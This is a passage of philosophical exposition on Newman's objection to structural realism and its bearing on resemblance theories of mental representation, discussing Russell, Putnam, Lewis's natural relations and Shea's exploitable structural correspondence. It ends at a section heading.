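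Ketland's version of the objection is that a structuralist who accepts only Ramsey sentences is hardly a realist about unobservable things. The view is nearly the same as Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, on which accepting a theory means believing only that it is right about what we can observe. Demopoulos and Friedman reach a similar conclusion about Russell. He introduced unperceived events because he rejected phenomenalism, the view that there are only perceptions, but his structuralism allows almost no claims about them that could be false.

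### Is structural knowledge trivial?

Votsis agrees that we learn nothing from being told that some relation has structure *W*, but he denies that this makes scientists' structural knowledge trivial. Scientists observe relations between things, work out the structure of those relations, and infer that corresponding relations between unobservable things have the same structure, rather than picking *W* out of set theory. He compares this to counting. We know from arithmetic that 133 and 123 make 256, but if we count two piles of 133 and 123 objects and get 256, we have still learned something about the objects.

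The comparison doesn't quite work. Arithmetic doesn't tell us how many objects are in the piles, so we learn something by counting them. But once we know the number of events, set theory does tell us that some relation among them has structure *W*, so observation can add something only if the claim is about a particular relation, such as the one that causes the relation we observe. Votsis seems to mean a particular relation when he uses the word "corresponding". If so, his structuralist knows something about how that relation is connected with perception, which is close to what Russell said in his letter. Votsis accepts that many relations would still fit, but thinks no theory of knowledge can do better.

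Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two ways of understanding Russell. If we replace every non-logical term in a theory with "there is some relation", the theory only makes a claim about how many things there are. But Russell may have meant that our knowledge singles out a structure up to isomorphism, so that we know how the relations between things are structured without knowing which things they are. Lutz considers this far from trivial. For example, if we know that the acquaintances among Newman's four people form a ring, we have ruled out 61 of the 64 possible patterns, even if we cannot tell who knows whom. But this depends on acquaintance being the relation in question, and Russell's difficulty was how we could know which relation is in question when nobody perceives it.

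### Putnam on reference

Hilary Putnam used similar reasoning in 1980 to challenge a common form of realism, which holds that even an ideal theory that passed every possible test might be false.

Demopoulos and Friedman set out the argument as follows. Suppose an ideal theory is consistent and all its observational consequences are true. Because it is consistent, it has a model, and we can choose one with as many items as there are things in the world. We can then pair the items with the things one to one, let "electron" refer to whatever things are paired with the model's electrons, and do the same for every other theoretical term. Under this interpretation, the theory is true. A realist who thinks the theory might be false must therefore explain why this interpretation doesn't give the meaning of its words.

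The obvious answer is that by "electron" we mean electrons, not these arbitrary partners. Putnam replied that any explanation of what we mean only adds sentences to the theory, and we can reinterpret those sentences in the same way. His opponents, including G. H. Merrill and David Lewis, answered that only some collections of things are eligible for a word to refer to.

Putnam assumed only a consistent set of sentences, whereas Newman assumed a structure and showed that any domain of the right size could have it. Landini points out that Putnam's method covers only first-order theories, which generalize about things but not about properties and relations. Russell's logic allowed generalizations about both, so Putnam's argument does not apply directly to him. Demopoulos and Friedman doubt that the argument refutes realism in general. They conclude only that something is wrong with accounts,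 such as Russell's, on which we stipulate the structure of the world instead of discovering it.

### Putnam on computation

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. A *finite automaton* is an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving from one to another. To implement it, a physical system must have states that correspond to the machine's states and change in the corresponding way. He used this to argue against functionalism, the theory that to have a mind is to have the right functional organization. If every rock has every such organization, functionalists cannot explain why people have minds and rocks do not.

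Consider an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Over four minutes, a rock warms slightly in the sun and is never in exactly the same physical condition twice. Call its conditions in successive minutes *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>, *r*<sub>3</sub> and *r*<sub>4</sub>. If we define A as "*r*<sub>1</sub> or *r*<sub>3</sub>" and B as "*r*<sub>2</sub> or *r*<sub>4</sub>", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does. We could do the same for a longer program by dividing the time into shorter intervals. Isaac objects that Putnam divides up the rock's behaviour after the fact and labels the pieces to match the machine, rather than discovering a structure that was already there.

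David Chalmers gave a more specific reply in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). He argued that the machine's rule must also hold for what the system would have done in other circumstances. For example, if the rock had been in A when it was actually in B, it should have moved to B next. Putnam's definitions don't guarantee this, because they only list conditions the rock actually went through. If a passing cloud had cooled the rock, it might have been in none of the four conditions, and the definitions wouldn't specify what should happen next.

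Chalmers found this requirement too weak on its own. Suppose an object contains a clock that keeps running whatever else happens and a dial that stays where someone sets it. We can label the successive clock readings A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and B, A, B, A when it is at 2. If the object had started in B instead of A, it would have gone to A, as the rule requires. In this way, a clock and a dial can implement any finite automaton that takes no input. Chalmers therefore turned to machines whose overall state consists of several smaller states, like the digits of a long number. Each smaller state must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the rule requires.

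### The argument against resemblance theories

Applied to representation, the objection begins with four steps:

1. According to resemblance theories, vehicles represent a target at least partly because there is a structural correspondence between them.
2. There is a structural correspondence if, under some way of matching vehicles with items in the target, some relation on the vehicles mirrors the target's relation.
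3. For every target with no more items than there are vehicles, there is such a relation and such a matching.
4. Therefore, the same vehicles have a structural correspondence with every target that is small enough.

These steps alone do not rule out a resemblance theory. To rule one out, critics must add one of three premises, each of which leads to a different conclusion.

If we add that a structural correspondence is enough for representation, then everything represents. Four marbles in a box would then represent Oslo, Berlin, Rome and Cairo in order of latitude, and also in order of population. This is a problem for Cummins, who wants his chess program to be able to make mistakes about the board. If any relation will do, every large enough region of the computer's memory matches every position, and the program can never be wrong. Cummins must therefore limit which relations count.

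Critics can instead add the premise that structural correspondence alone determines what vehicles represent, and conclude that content is indeterminate. Content could be indeterminate even if some vehicles are representations for another reason, such as an animal's use of them. In *Scientific Representation and the Semantic View of Theories*, Frigg (2006) gives an example that doesn't depend on artificial relations. A pendulum and certain electric circuits have the same structure, so a model of the pendulum is isomorphic to both, although it represents only the pendulum. Excluding arbitrary lists of pairs would not solve this problem.

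Frigg also shows that one target can have several structures. The four hydrogen atoms in a methane molecule lie at the corners of a tetrahedron. If we count the corners as items and the edges as connections, there are four items, each connected to all the others. If we count the edges as items and say that two are related when they meet, there are six items, each meeting four of the other five. The two structures are not isomorphic, but both describe the real shape of the molecule. Frigg notes that this differs from Newman's theorem, which relies on purely formal relations. Even a perfect match therefore doesn't settle how we should divide up the target.

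The third option is to add that something that holds between the vehicles and every small enough target cannot explain why the vehicles represent one target in particular, or why using them leads to success. It follows that resemblance explains nothing. For example, some relation on a good map matches the terrain, but so does some relation on a bad map, so the match can't explain why walkers do better with the good one. This is the most troubling conclusion for moderate resemblance theorists, who can reject the other two premises but want structure to explain something.

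Frigg considers a theory on which a model represents its target if the two are isomorphic and a user intends the model to represent the target. The intention explains why the model represents the pendulum and not the circuit, so the isomorphism is no longer needed for that. Frigg thinks isomorphism can still describe one way of representing, among others. He adds that appealing to intention doesn't explain much either, since we want to know how someone comes to use one thing to represent another.

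Peter Godfrey-Smith raised the problem for theories of mental representation in 1996. Nicholas Shea has since used it to argue that a structural correspondence matters only if a system exploits it. Mauricio Suárez (2003) attacked isomorphism as an account of scientific representation, partly with a different argument, which Frigg traces to Nelson Goodman's work on pictures. Isomorphism runs in both directions, and everything is isomorphic to itself. But a portrait represents its sitter without the sitter representing the portrait, and most things do not represent themselves. This argument would count against isomorphism even if isomorphisms were rare. It is weaker against looser mappings, some of which run in only one direction.

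### How the case differs from Russell's

Russell could not answer Newman by naming the relation, because he had claimed that we do not know the relations between unperceived events. A theorist of representation has made no such claim. Someone who studies a rat's place cells can name a relation on each side, such as "tends to fire together with" for the cells and "is close to" for the locations. The claim that these relations match could easily be false. Newman wrote that the only important statements about structure concern the structure produced by "a given, definite, relation".

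The two cases differ because they involve different questions. Russell asked what perceivers can know about the world from their perceptions alone. A theory of representation is about what an animal's brain states represent, not how the animal could justify its beliefs. Neuroscientists can examine the animal's brain and its surroundings separately and compare them, so it doesn't matter whether the animal can do the same.

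Isaac describes experiments in which the match had to be discovered. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They knew that nerves connected the eye with these cells, but not which features of a scene the cells responded to. They tried spots of light and dark without success. Then someone pushed a slide too far into the projector, a line moved across the cat's field of view, and a cell fired. They had found that the cells respond to edges moving at particular angles. Unlike Putnam with his rock, they could not define the features of the scene to suit the cells.

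Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler could specify both relations in their 1971 experiment on mental rotation. They showed people two pictures and asked whether both showed the same three-dimensional object. The time people took to answer increased linearly with the angle between the two views. One relation was a difference in angle and the other a difference in time, and set theory does not guarantee that the two will match.

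For claims like these, step 2 of the argument is too loose, because it counts a match under any relation. But this only partly helps resemblance theorists, because the researchers chose which relations to compare, and the same brain cells stand in many others. Some fire earlier than others, some lie closer to the surface of the brain, and some use more energy. If a match under "tends to fire together with" matters only because researchers find that relation interesting, then what the brain represents depends on an outside interpreter, which resemblance was supposed to make unnecessary.

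Isaac thinks that the way we investigate something limits which relations are candidates for a match, whether or not those relations are special in themselves. He says the limits come from experimental methods and the available mathematics for scientific theories, and from physiology, environment and evolution for mental representations. The latter are facts about the animal and its history, so they are at least the right kind of fact to select a relation without an interpreter. But cells' firing times, positions and energy use are all physiological facts, so a resemblance theorist still has to explain why one of these relations counts and the others do not.

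## Restricting the comparison to natural relations

One reply to the objection is that only *natural relations* should count, rather than any list of pairs. A natural relation marks a real similarity or difference between things, as "heavier than" does. David Lewis made the best-known case for this distinction while defending realism against Putnam. Isaac also holds that only some relations will do, but for a different reason.

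### Lewis on reference

*Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) begins with a detective who suspects that one person committed a series of murders and decides to call that person Jack the Ripper. The name refers to whoever best fits the detective's description. This works because the other words in the description already have meanings. On Lewis's reading, Putnam applies this method to all our words at once, so almost no consistent theory could be false. Lewis found this incredible and concluded that something besides our theory must limit what our words refer to.

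Lewis took the limit from G. H. Merrill, who recommended it to realists but was not one himself. Some classes are better candidates for reference than others because their members really resemble each other. Merrill thought a class either qualified or didn't, but Lewis made it a matter of degree. He ranked the class of silver things above metal things, then green things, then "grue" things, which are either green and examined before a certain date or blue and not examined before then. He ranked even the grue things above most classes, whose members have nothing in common.

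Lewis thought that physics discovers the most natural properties, such as mass and charge. Other properties are more natural the more simply we can define them in terms of these. A definition of "cat" in terms of physics would be very long, but a definition of a random assortment of objects would be far longer. He held that the correct interpretation of a language best balances making its speakers' theory true with giving their words natural referents. "Electron" therefore refers to electrons rather than to the arbitrary objects that Putnam's argument assigns to it.

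### Blocking the construction

*Structural Representation Again* applies Lewis's distinction to representation. In the post's terms, a model "r-represents" the world if it represents the world relative to some relations, natural or not, and "Lewis-represents" the world if it does so relative to some natural relations. Newman's argument threatens to make the first notion trivial. The post holds that the second escapes the argument, at least at first sight, because there are far fewer natural relations. The second notion would exclude, for example, the property of being either an electron or a cheese sandwich.

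A theory of inner representation has to restrict the relations in both the model and the world. In the post, the model's relations are given and we are free to choose the relations in the world. In the example of the four activation states, the cities' order was given and we invented a relation on the states. We could also have kept "has a higher first activation than" and copied it onto a spoon, a cloud, a tax and a Tuesday. The states would then match these four items, but under an order with no basis in the items.

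The construction still produces a list of pairs that matches the target, but it doesn't show that the list corresponds to a natural relation. Step 3 of the argument against resemblance theories was that there is always a relation on the vehicles that mirrors the target's. If we insert "natural" before "relation", this becomes a claim about particular vehicles, and it may be false.

The restriction also lets a structural match explain success again. The dots on a bad map match the terrain under some relation defined by a list of pairs, but not under a natural relation such as "to the left of". Walkers who rely on the positions of the dots will therefore do better with a good map.

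### Isaac on relations specified in advance

Isaac objects that the construction addresses the wrong question. He again compares it to reordering the fractions to match the whole numbers.

Even a sensible new order doesn't show whether two sets match under the original one. For example, we can list the positive fractions in lowest terms by the sum of numerator and denominator, putting the smaller numerator first when the sums are equal. The list begins 1/1, 1/2, 2/1, 1/3, 3/1, 1/4, 2/3, and it has the same order as the whole numbers. The rule is simple, and mathematicians use similar lists to show that there are no more fractions than whole numbers, but it doesn't show whether the two sets match under "less than". Isaac's condition therefore differs from Lewis's, because it depends on whether someone specified the relation in advance or introduced it only to secure a match, not on whether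 the relation is natural.

Isaac traces the mistake to confusing a thing with a mathematical model of it. We can model a rock as having any states we like, but doing so does not give the rock those states.

He also wants a reason to expect the match, such as a mechanism that produces the mapping. In a camera, light travels from the scene to the film along the same straight lines a geometer would draw to construct the projection. The eye's lens projects a scene onto the retina in the same way, and nerves carry the pattern to the visual cortex, so Hubel and Wiesel could expect a structural correspondence before they found the features that the cat's cells respond to.

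A mechanism can determine which vehicle goes with which item, which naturalness does not. This makes an accidental match much less likely. But a mechanism does not pick out a single target. Activity in the cortex, for example, corresponds to the pattern on the retina as well as to the scene. A mechanism also does not guarantee representation. The widths of a tree's rings depend systematically on the weather in past summers, but few people would say that the tree represents the weather to itself.

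### Who decides what is natural?

Many relations that animals need to track are far from physics. Two surfaces can reflect different mixtures of wavelengths and still look the same to us, so colour similarity depends partly on our eyes. Social rank among baboons depends on which animal gives way to which. If a relation has to be close to physics to count as natural, a brain cannot represent either of these relations by resemblance.

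A looser standard would admit both, but it might also admit relations that the reply is supposed to exclude. The relation that we constructed by drawing lots put the four activation states in the order *b*, *d*, *a*, *c*. No weighted sum of the two activations gives this order, but a slightly more complicated formula does. If *x* is the first activation and *y* the second, then

*y*² − *x*² + 8*x* − 2*y*

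is 20 for *b*, 16 for *d*, 14 for *a* and 10 for *c*. "Has a higher value of this formula than" is much easier to define in physical terms than "outranks". If short definitions make relations natural, the relation we made up is more natural than social rank.

Lewis's standard works better for larger domains. A short formula can fit a random ordering of four states, but a formula for a random ordering of several thousand would usually be about as long as the list itself.

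 The standard is therefore least reliable in small examples.

A resemblance theorist could instead call a relation natural if some science needs it, as the study of animal behaviour needs social rank and the study of vision needs colour similarity. Bueno and Meier (2019), in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, defend a related view about scientific theories. They adapt Rudolf Carnap's idea of "founded" relations, which are physical relations we can experience. On their account, scientists rule out arbitrary relations when they specify what a theory is about, such as particles, genes or markets, and how they intend to apply it.

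This is a reasonable account of theories, because their authors can specify such things, but a rat doesn't specify what its place cells are about. Isaac's appeal to how we investigate things has a similar limitation. It may be enough to make a neuroscientist's claim testable, but the rat's brain presumably represented places before anyone studied it.

There may also be more than one kind of naturalness. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* separates the properties that are natural for the purposes of meaning from those that support predictions about new cases, and points out that part of Lewis's theory is wrong unless these are the same properties. A resemblance theorist would similarly have to show that the relations that matter for representation are the ones Lewis had in mind.

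### Is naturalness "just more theory"?

Putnam's reply to his critics, that their explanations are just more theory, also applies to Lewis. If we add the sentence "Words refer only to natural classes" to our theory, Putnam can reinterpret "natural" so that the sentence is true even though "cat" refers to an arbitrary class.

Lewis replied that the classes must be natural, and that it is not enough for a sentence about naturalness to be true under some interpretation. Similarly, if a bridge must bear ten tonnes, an engineer cannot meet the requirement by redefining "tonne".

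Putnam could ask what gives the words in this reply their meaning, and raise the same problem for every answer. Lewis conceded that a sceptic can always win a debate this way, but he denied that winning makes the sceptic right. The limit on reference might exist, and might even give meaning to the words we use to describe it. Lewis thought Putnam's answer was tempting because we imagine that we decide how our words refer. If we did, any limit would be one more thing we had said or thought, and so open to reinterpretation.

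Lewis's reply is convincing, and even more so for inner representations. A rat has no theory of natural relations for Putnam to reinterpret, and its cells fire at different rates whatever anyone means by "natural". If Putnam questioned what the theorist means by "natural", he could equally question what "vehicle" and "isomorphism" mean, and then nobody could state the objection either.

### Necessity instead of naturalness

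Melia and Saatsi (2006), in *Ramseyfication and theoretical content*, try to save Ramsey sentences without relying on natural properties. Scientists sometimes discover that a property they considered natural is a mixture of several, and a structural realist wants the Ramsey sentence to survive such discoveries. Melia and Saatsi suggest adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that".

In the earlier example, a Ramsey sentence about a fever virus was true because we could choose a relation between the people with a fever, Ann and Ben, and an electron in the Sun. The new phrase rules out that relation because the link it makes between fever and the electron is not necessary. If Cal had also had a fever, the relation would not have connected him to the electron. But we can choose another relation that, in every possible situation, connects the electron to whoever has a fever in that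 situation. The link is then necessary, and we still haven't said anything about a virus.

Dewar proves a general version of this result in an early draft of *Ramsey equivalence* (2016), building on work by Zanja Yudell. If a suitable model of the theory matches the observable facts in each possible situation, we can choose relations that make the modal sentence true. In *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism* (2010), Yudell concludes that the modal proposal effectively needs the restriction to natural properties that Melia and Saatsi reject.

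We can use the same trick for representation by defining a relation that, in any possible situation, orders the four activation states by the populations their cities have in that situation. If Oslo outgrew Cairo, Oslo's state would move to the top of the order without any change in the network.

We could rule this out by requiring the relation to depend only on the activations. The network's states would then have to change when the populations did. But a network could meet this requirement by using a table that assigns a randomly chosen pattern to each possible population. Someone with the table could work out from the patterns which city was larger, but the patterns for three million and 3.1 million people would be no more alike than those for three million and 20 million. Because such a network would have a code for population without having a map of it, necessity cannot replace naturalness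 in a theory based on resemblance.

### Dewar's objection to restricted Ramsey sentences

In the later version of *Ramsey equivalence* (2017), Dewar argues that a Ramsey sentence would not capture a theory's structural content even if it were restricted to natural properties. If it did, two theories would have the same structural content exactly when their Ramsey sentences were logically equivalent. Dewar shows that this test gives the wrong results whether the restriction is strict or loose.

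Suppose that only a fixed list of natural properties counts. The theories "Something is *F*" and "Something is not *G*" are equivalent if we translate *G* as "not *F*". But their Ramsey sentences are "Some natural property applies to something" and "Some natural property fails to apply to something". If the only natural property in a world applies to everything there, the first Ramsey sentence is true and the second is false.

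Suppose instead that we also count every property we can define from those on the list. The two Ramsey sentences are then equivalent, but so are others that should not be. For example, "Every *Q* is an *R*" is not trivial, but its Ramsey sentence is, because we can choose the same property for *Q* and *R*. It is therefore equivalent to the Ramsey sentence of the trivial theory "Everything is either *P* or not *P*".

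If the rules for definitions are generous enough, the restriction excludes nothing. Newman noted that if we can name things, we can define any relation by listing its pairs. Melia and Saatsi add that we don't need names if each thing has a unique combination of qualities. Each of the four activation states has one. For example, *b* is the only state with a first activation of 2 and a second of 4. We can therefore describe each of the six pairs in the relation we drew by lots, and define the relation by joining those descriptions with "or".

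Dewar's conclusion does not apply directly to representation, because a resemblance theorist has to say when vehicles match a target, and this does not require a single sentence that captures all of a theory's structural content. But the problem about definitions does apply. Suppose a cell in one animal fires faster as the animal approaches its nest, and a cell in another fires more slowly. It would be strange if only the first could represent closeness because "faster than" was on the list of natural relations and "slower than" was not. The theorist must therefore allow some definitions but limit their length. Lewis's degrees of naturalness provide a way to do this, though without a sharp boundary.

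### Accidental matches between natural structures

Even if we can say which relations are natural, many natural structures are alike. Orders such as "heavier than" and "older than" are one example, and rings are another. The twelve hours on a clock face, the twelve months and twelve evenly spaced hues each form a ring, so twelve brain states arranged in a ring would match all three.

Suppose a mechanism already pairs each internal state with one of four cities, and a researcher compares the cities' latitudes with twenty natural quantities of the states, such as activation levels and firing times. If the quantities are unrelated to latitude and to each other, each has a one in 12 chance of putting the states in the order of the cities' latitudes or its exact reverse. The chance that at least one of the twenty does so is about 82 per cent. With ten cities, it falls to about one in 91,000. The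 restriction to natural relations is therefore much more informative when the target has many items and something other than the match determines the pairing.

Richer structures can still leave the target unsettled, because natural relations are often correlated. If the distances between ten brain states match the distances between ten cities, they will probably also come close to matching the flight times, since flights between more distant cities usually take longer. The states then resemble two targets. Distance and flight time are both real features of the world, so naturalness alone cannot determine which of them the states represent.

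## Requiring that processing depends on the relation

A system's vehicles stand in many natural relations at once, and the philosopher Nicholas Shea selects among them by their effects. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), he argues that an isomorphism can help determine what something represents only if the system uses it. Systems often do not use an isomorphism even when there is a clear one.

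### Cells that match by colour

Suppose four places lie in a row from west to east, and a rat has one place cell for each. By chance, each cell is slightly paler than the cell for the next place to the east. "Paler than" among the cells then matches "further west than" among the places. The relation between the shades is physical, and each cell is paired with the place where it fires, so nobody has chosen the pairing to secure a match. Restricting the comparison to natural relations would not exclude this case.

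But the rat can't use the match because, as Shea notes in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), processing in the hippocampus is not sensitive to the colour of the cells. If we could dye all four the same shade without harming them, the rat would behave as before. A cell's position within its layer of the hippocampus doesn't matter either, because only its connections to other cells affect what happens next.

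It can be hard to tell whether a relation is idle in this way. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the retina, so the cells form a map of the retina. Shea reports that neuroscientists still debate the significance of this layout, and that a central issue is whether later processing is sensitive to where the cells are. If it is not, the animal may not be using the layout as a map.

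The causal condition also distinguishes relations that hold of the same pairs. Suppose place cells activate each other exactly when they are adjacent in a ranking by shade. Dyeing the cells would change which ones are adjacent in shade but not which ones activate each other, and cutting their connections would do the reverse. Treated extensionally, as sets of pairs, the two relations would be identical. The construction supplies only a set of pairs, which has no effects on anything.

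### Shea's definition

Let *R* be a relation on a system's vehicles and *S* a relation on some things in the world. Shea calls a match between them an *exploitable structural correspondence* if it meets three conditions:

1. There is a structural correspondence between *R* and *S*.
2. Processing in the system is systematically sensitive to *R*.
3. *S* and the things it relates are significant to the system.

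The first condition requires the mapping to preserve the relation in both directions, as in Artiga's formula. Every thing must have at least one vehicle mapped to it, but several vehicles may share a thing. Shea also accepts approximate matches. For example, if two cells that activate each other stand for the same place, their activation wrongly indicates a small distance where there is none, which Shea treats as a slight inaccuracy.

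The third condition concerns the target, and what counts as significant depends on the system's tasks. The system can exploit a correspondence that meets all three conditions, but it does so only if the correspondence also helps explain how the system performs those tasks.

The second condition is causal sensitivity. To be systematic, a relation must have the same kind of effect wherever it holds. If one place cell activating another counts as one step when the rat compares routes, it must count as one step for every such pair. If the relation comes in degrees, as the delay between two cells firing does, the effects of delays of 1, 2 and 3 milliseconds must follow a common rule. Shea suggests that *R* might have to appear in a scientific law about the system that supports predictions about new cases, but he leaves the exact analysis to the general philosophy of causation.

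The requirement concerns the relations a system is sensitive to now, and these can change. Before children learn to count, the sounds "one", "two" and "three" have no order that affects their thinking. Once they know the sequence by heart, thinking of a word tends to bring the next to mind, and they can use this order to reason about numbers.

Shea also requires *R* to exist independently of how later processing responds to the vehicles. He directs this against the psychologist Randy Gallistel, who allows isomorphisms that depend on an "interpretive code". Written numerals, for instance, have no physical order, but a reader's rules can order them. Shea objects that a table listing a response for each symbol would then be enough for an isomorphism, because we could define a relation between any two symbols by comparing the responses to them.

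He uses the Survey of India, the colonial project to map the country, to show how demanding the full definition is. The pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded to India's settlements, mountains and rivers under some relation or other. The surveyors' achievement was to make distances on the ground correspond to spacing on paper, a relation that people can easily use.

### Place cells and route planning

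Shea reproduces recordings from 32 place cells in a rat moving around a square arena. One cell fired only when the rat was in the top-right corner, and another when it was halfway down the left side. Together, the cells indicated very accurately where the rat was.

This sensitivity to location does not by itself give the rat a map. The rat could learn to pull a lever in the top-right corner by associating the cell for that corner with food, without using any relation between cells. The relation that matters for a map is co-activation, the tendency of cells for nearby places to activate each other. The cells are not physically arranged like the places. Shea suggests that co-activation could develop by association, as the rat explores and the cells fire one after another.

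Place cells produce some sequences offline, when their firing no longer depends on where the rat is. Some of these sequences repeat routes the rat has taken. Others match routes it is about to take, including routes to food that it has seen but not yet reached. In most of the route-planning models that Shea describes, activity starts at the cell for the food's location and spreads outwards through the connected cells.

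Suppose a rat can get from its nest to food through A, or through B and then C. Connections between cells match the paths between places, and a signal takes 10 milliseconds to cross each connection. A signal that starts at the food's cell reaches the nest's cell after 20 milliseconds by way of A, and after 30 by way of C and B. The signal from A arrives first, so the rat takes the shorter route, through A.

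Now suppose we weaken the connection between the cells for A and those for the food, so that a signal takes 40 milliseconds to cross it. The signal through A now takes 50 milliseconds, and the rat sets off towards B. The paths are the same, and each cell still fires in its own place. Changing only a relation between two vehicles has changed the rat's choice.

A rat that plans in this way meets the causal condition, but it is less certain that real rats plan this way. Shea says the evidence suggests that they use these sequences to plan, but he only supposes for the sake of argument that they choose the shortest one. Facchin, who is more sceptical, argues in *Neural Representations Unobserved* that nobody has observed a structural representation in neural activity at any scale. If he is right, the place-cell models show what it would take to meet the condition, but not that any brain meets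 it.

The evidence from human brains is also indirect. People differ in how similar they find objects, and Shea cites a 2014 study by Charest and colleagues in which the distances between a person's patterns of brain activity predicted that person's own judgements. He concludes that people probably use these distances to judge similarity. He also warns that the distances can predict things such as reaction times even if the brain doesn't use the distances in any computation. Something else might produce both the distances and the judgements. The best way to find out would be to change the distances and see whether the judgements changed.

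### One vehicle at a time

Robert Cummins describes a toy car that can drive through a winding track without detecting where it is. A pin runs along a slot in a card and steers the wheels, so when the slot bends right, the car turns right. As the car moves, cog wheels on its axle pull the card along. The distance between two bends in the slot therefore determines how far the car travels between turns. If someone moved the second bend along the card, the car would turn in the wrong place.

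Shea contrasts this with a car that constantly detects its location and sets the pin to match. The card matches the track just as well, but the car isn't exploiting the match. We could cut the card into short strips and shuffle them, and the car would still steer correctly as long as its detector picked out the right strip. This car's steering depends on each point of the card individually, not on how the points are spaced, as the first car's does.

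Vervet monkeys also respond to vehicles one at a time. They have one alarm call for eagles, one for leopards and one for snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can define a relation on the calls that matches "higher than". But a monkey that hears the eagle call only needs it to be a reliable sign of eagles, and doesn't compare it with the other two calls.

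The honeybee's dance is a harder case because similar dances indicate similar directions. Shea borrows Peter Godfrey-Smith's term *organised* for such a family of signals, in which a single rule gives the content of every vehicle and similar vehicles have similar contents. In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, he distinguishes these families from structural representations, in which a relation between vehicles itself represents a relation between the things they stand for. The bees that follow a dance respond to that dance alone, so on Shea's view the dances are organised but do not form a structural representation.

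Organisation is still useful because one mechanism can handle every dance, including dances for distances that never came up while the system was evolving, and a small error in the dance leads to only a small error in the flight.

Organised vehicles can also take part in calculations. Suppose one neuron fires ten times a second for each object in a group, and another does the same for a second group. With groups of two and three objects, the neurons fire 20 and 30 times a second. A third neuron that adds these rates fires 50 times a second, which stands for five objects. Shea points out that the calculation uses the two rates, but that no relation between them represents a relation between the groups.

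When processing depends on each vehicle separately, we can define as many relations between the vehicles as we like. None of them affects what the system does, so causal sensitivity gives us no reason to choose one over another. This is why organisation among the vehicles isn't enough to support a resemblance theory. For example, bees that follow a dance would fly in the same direction whatever other dances had been performed that day. The connection between the angle of that dance and the location of the nectar explains where they go, rather than any relation between dances.

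The connections between the rat's cells can determine what a cell stands for even when the cell's own responses cannot. Shea imagines a new cell that joins the network but never fires in response to the rat's current location. It could still stand for a place because of its connections to other cells, just as an unlabelled dot on a map can stand for a town because of its distances from other dots.

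Some writers define structural representation more loosely. In *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, Heemskerk and Piccinini question why Shea requires the relation between vehicles to itself represent something, when Gallistel and others only require it to mirror a relation in the target. The looser definition may suit other purposes, but mirroring is too easy to find when any relation counts, so anyone who adopts it needs another way to exclude arbitrary relations.

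Sensitivity to a relation isn't sufficient for structural representation either. The closer an object is, the more the eyes turn inwards to focus on it. If the eyes are 6 centimetres apart, their directions differ by about 11.4 degrees for an object 30 centimetres straight ahead and about 5.7 degrees for one at 60 centimetres. Shea considers a brain that has a signal for each eye's direction and uses the difference between the signals to guide the hand. The brain is sensitive to a relation between these two vehicles, but on his account the relation represents the object's distance, not a relation between the eyes.

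### Can an arbitrary relation have effects?

Earlier we constructed a relation by drawing lots, which put four activation states in the order *b*, *d*, *a*, *c*. Suppose a later part of the network stores the six ordered pairs in this relation and switches on a unit whenever two successive states match a stored pair. Processing now depends on whether a pair is on the list. Shea's requirement that the relation exist independently of the response excludes this case, because the six pairs have nothing in common except that they switch on the unit.

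A network could also produce the same order by calculating the formula that fits it, *y*² − *x*² + 8*x* − 2*y*, for each state and comparing the results. It would treat these four states exactly as the table does, but it could also place a new state such as (3, 3), for which the table has no entry. That state scores 18, so it belongs between *b* at 20 and *d* at 16. The network's sensitivity to the order is systematic, and the formula has these values whether or not anything responds to them.

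Shea can accept this second case because the network has machinery for calculating the order, even though the order looks arbitrary to us. We can't give a network such machinery by writing down a list. The condition therefore admits some relations that are far from natural in Lewis's sense, provided that the system responds to them.

Shea's account still raises questions about naturalness. Consider the relation "activates or, after the year 2100, is paler than". Until 2100, it holds between the same place cells as "activates", so every experiment before then would give the same results for both. To say that the rat is sensitive only to activation, we must already distinguish real causes from artificial combinations. Shea replies that every science relies on this distinction, so it is not a special problem for theories of representation. That is fair, but it means that causal sensitivity cannot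 replace every appeal to natural properties. Interventions alone also fail to remove the triviality if we can describe the system's states however we like.

Several relations may still meet this condition. Neural processing is sensitive to differences in firing rate, and often to the exact timing of signals. Shea notes that synchrony between two neurons is irrelevant unless something downstream can detect it. If it is detectable, synchrony and firing rate may both meet the condition, and each may match a different target.

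### What remains free on the target side

In the example of the nest and the food, the connections between the five cells form a ring that runs from the nest's cell to the cells for A, the food, C and B, then back to the nest's cell. Five places make ten pairs, and each pair may or may not have a path between them, so there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible patterns of paths. If any relation on the cells will do, the cells match all of these patterns. If only co-activation counts, they match only the 12 that form a ring. If we also pair each cell with the place where it fires, they match only one.

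These figures measure how much harder it is to find an isomorphism when the condition restricts which relations among the vehicles we can use. We can no longer invent a relation on the cells to fit whatever paths we find.

But requiring causal sensitivity does not limit what the target can be. Five people at a round table also form a ring under "sits next to", so the five cells match them as well. Signals would travel between the rat's cells in the same way whether we compared the cells with the places or with the people, so how the signals travel gives no reason to choose the places as the target.

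The rat's surroundings may also contain rival targets. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Williams points out that a system may match one structure only because it matches another that better explains what the system does. Shea looks to the tasks the system performs to decide between them.

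## Requiring that the match explains success at a task

The rat's five place cells match a ring of paths and also a ring of people at a table. We can choose between these targets by looking at what the rat needs its map for. If the people leave, that match disappears, but the rat finds its food as easily as before. If someone blocks the path between A and the food, the match with the paths gets worse, and the rat sets off towards A and has to turn back.

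Williams calls this dependence *success relevance* and uses an example to distinguish it from causal sensitivity. Suppose that, by chance, the distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain may be sensitive to the distances between its own patterns, so the example can meet the causal condition. But the match is unlikely to explain how the frog catches flies, because the frog could catch just as many if a collision scattered the asteroids.

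### Three conditions

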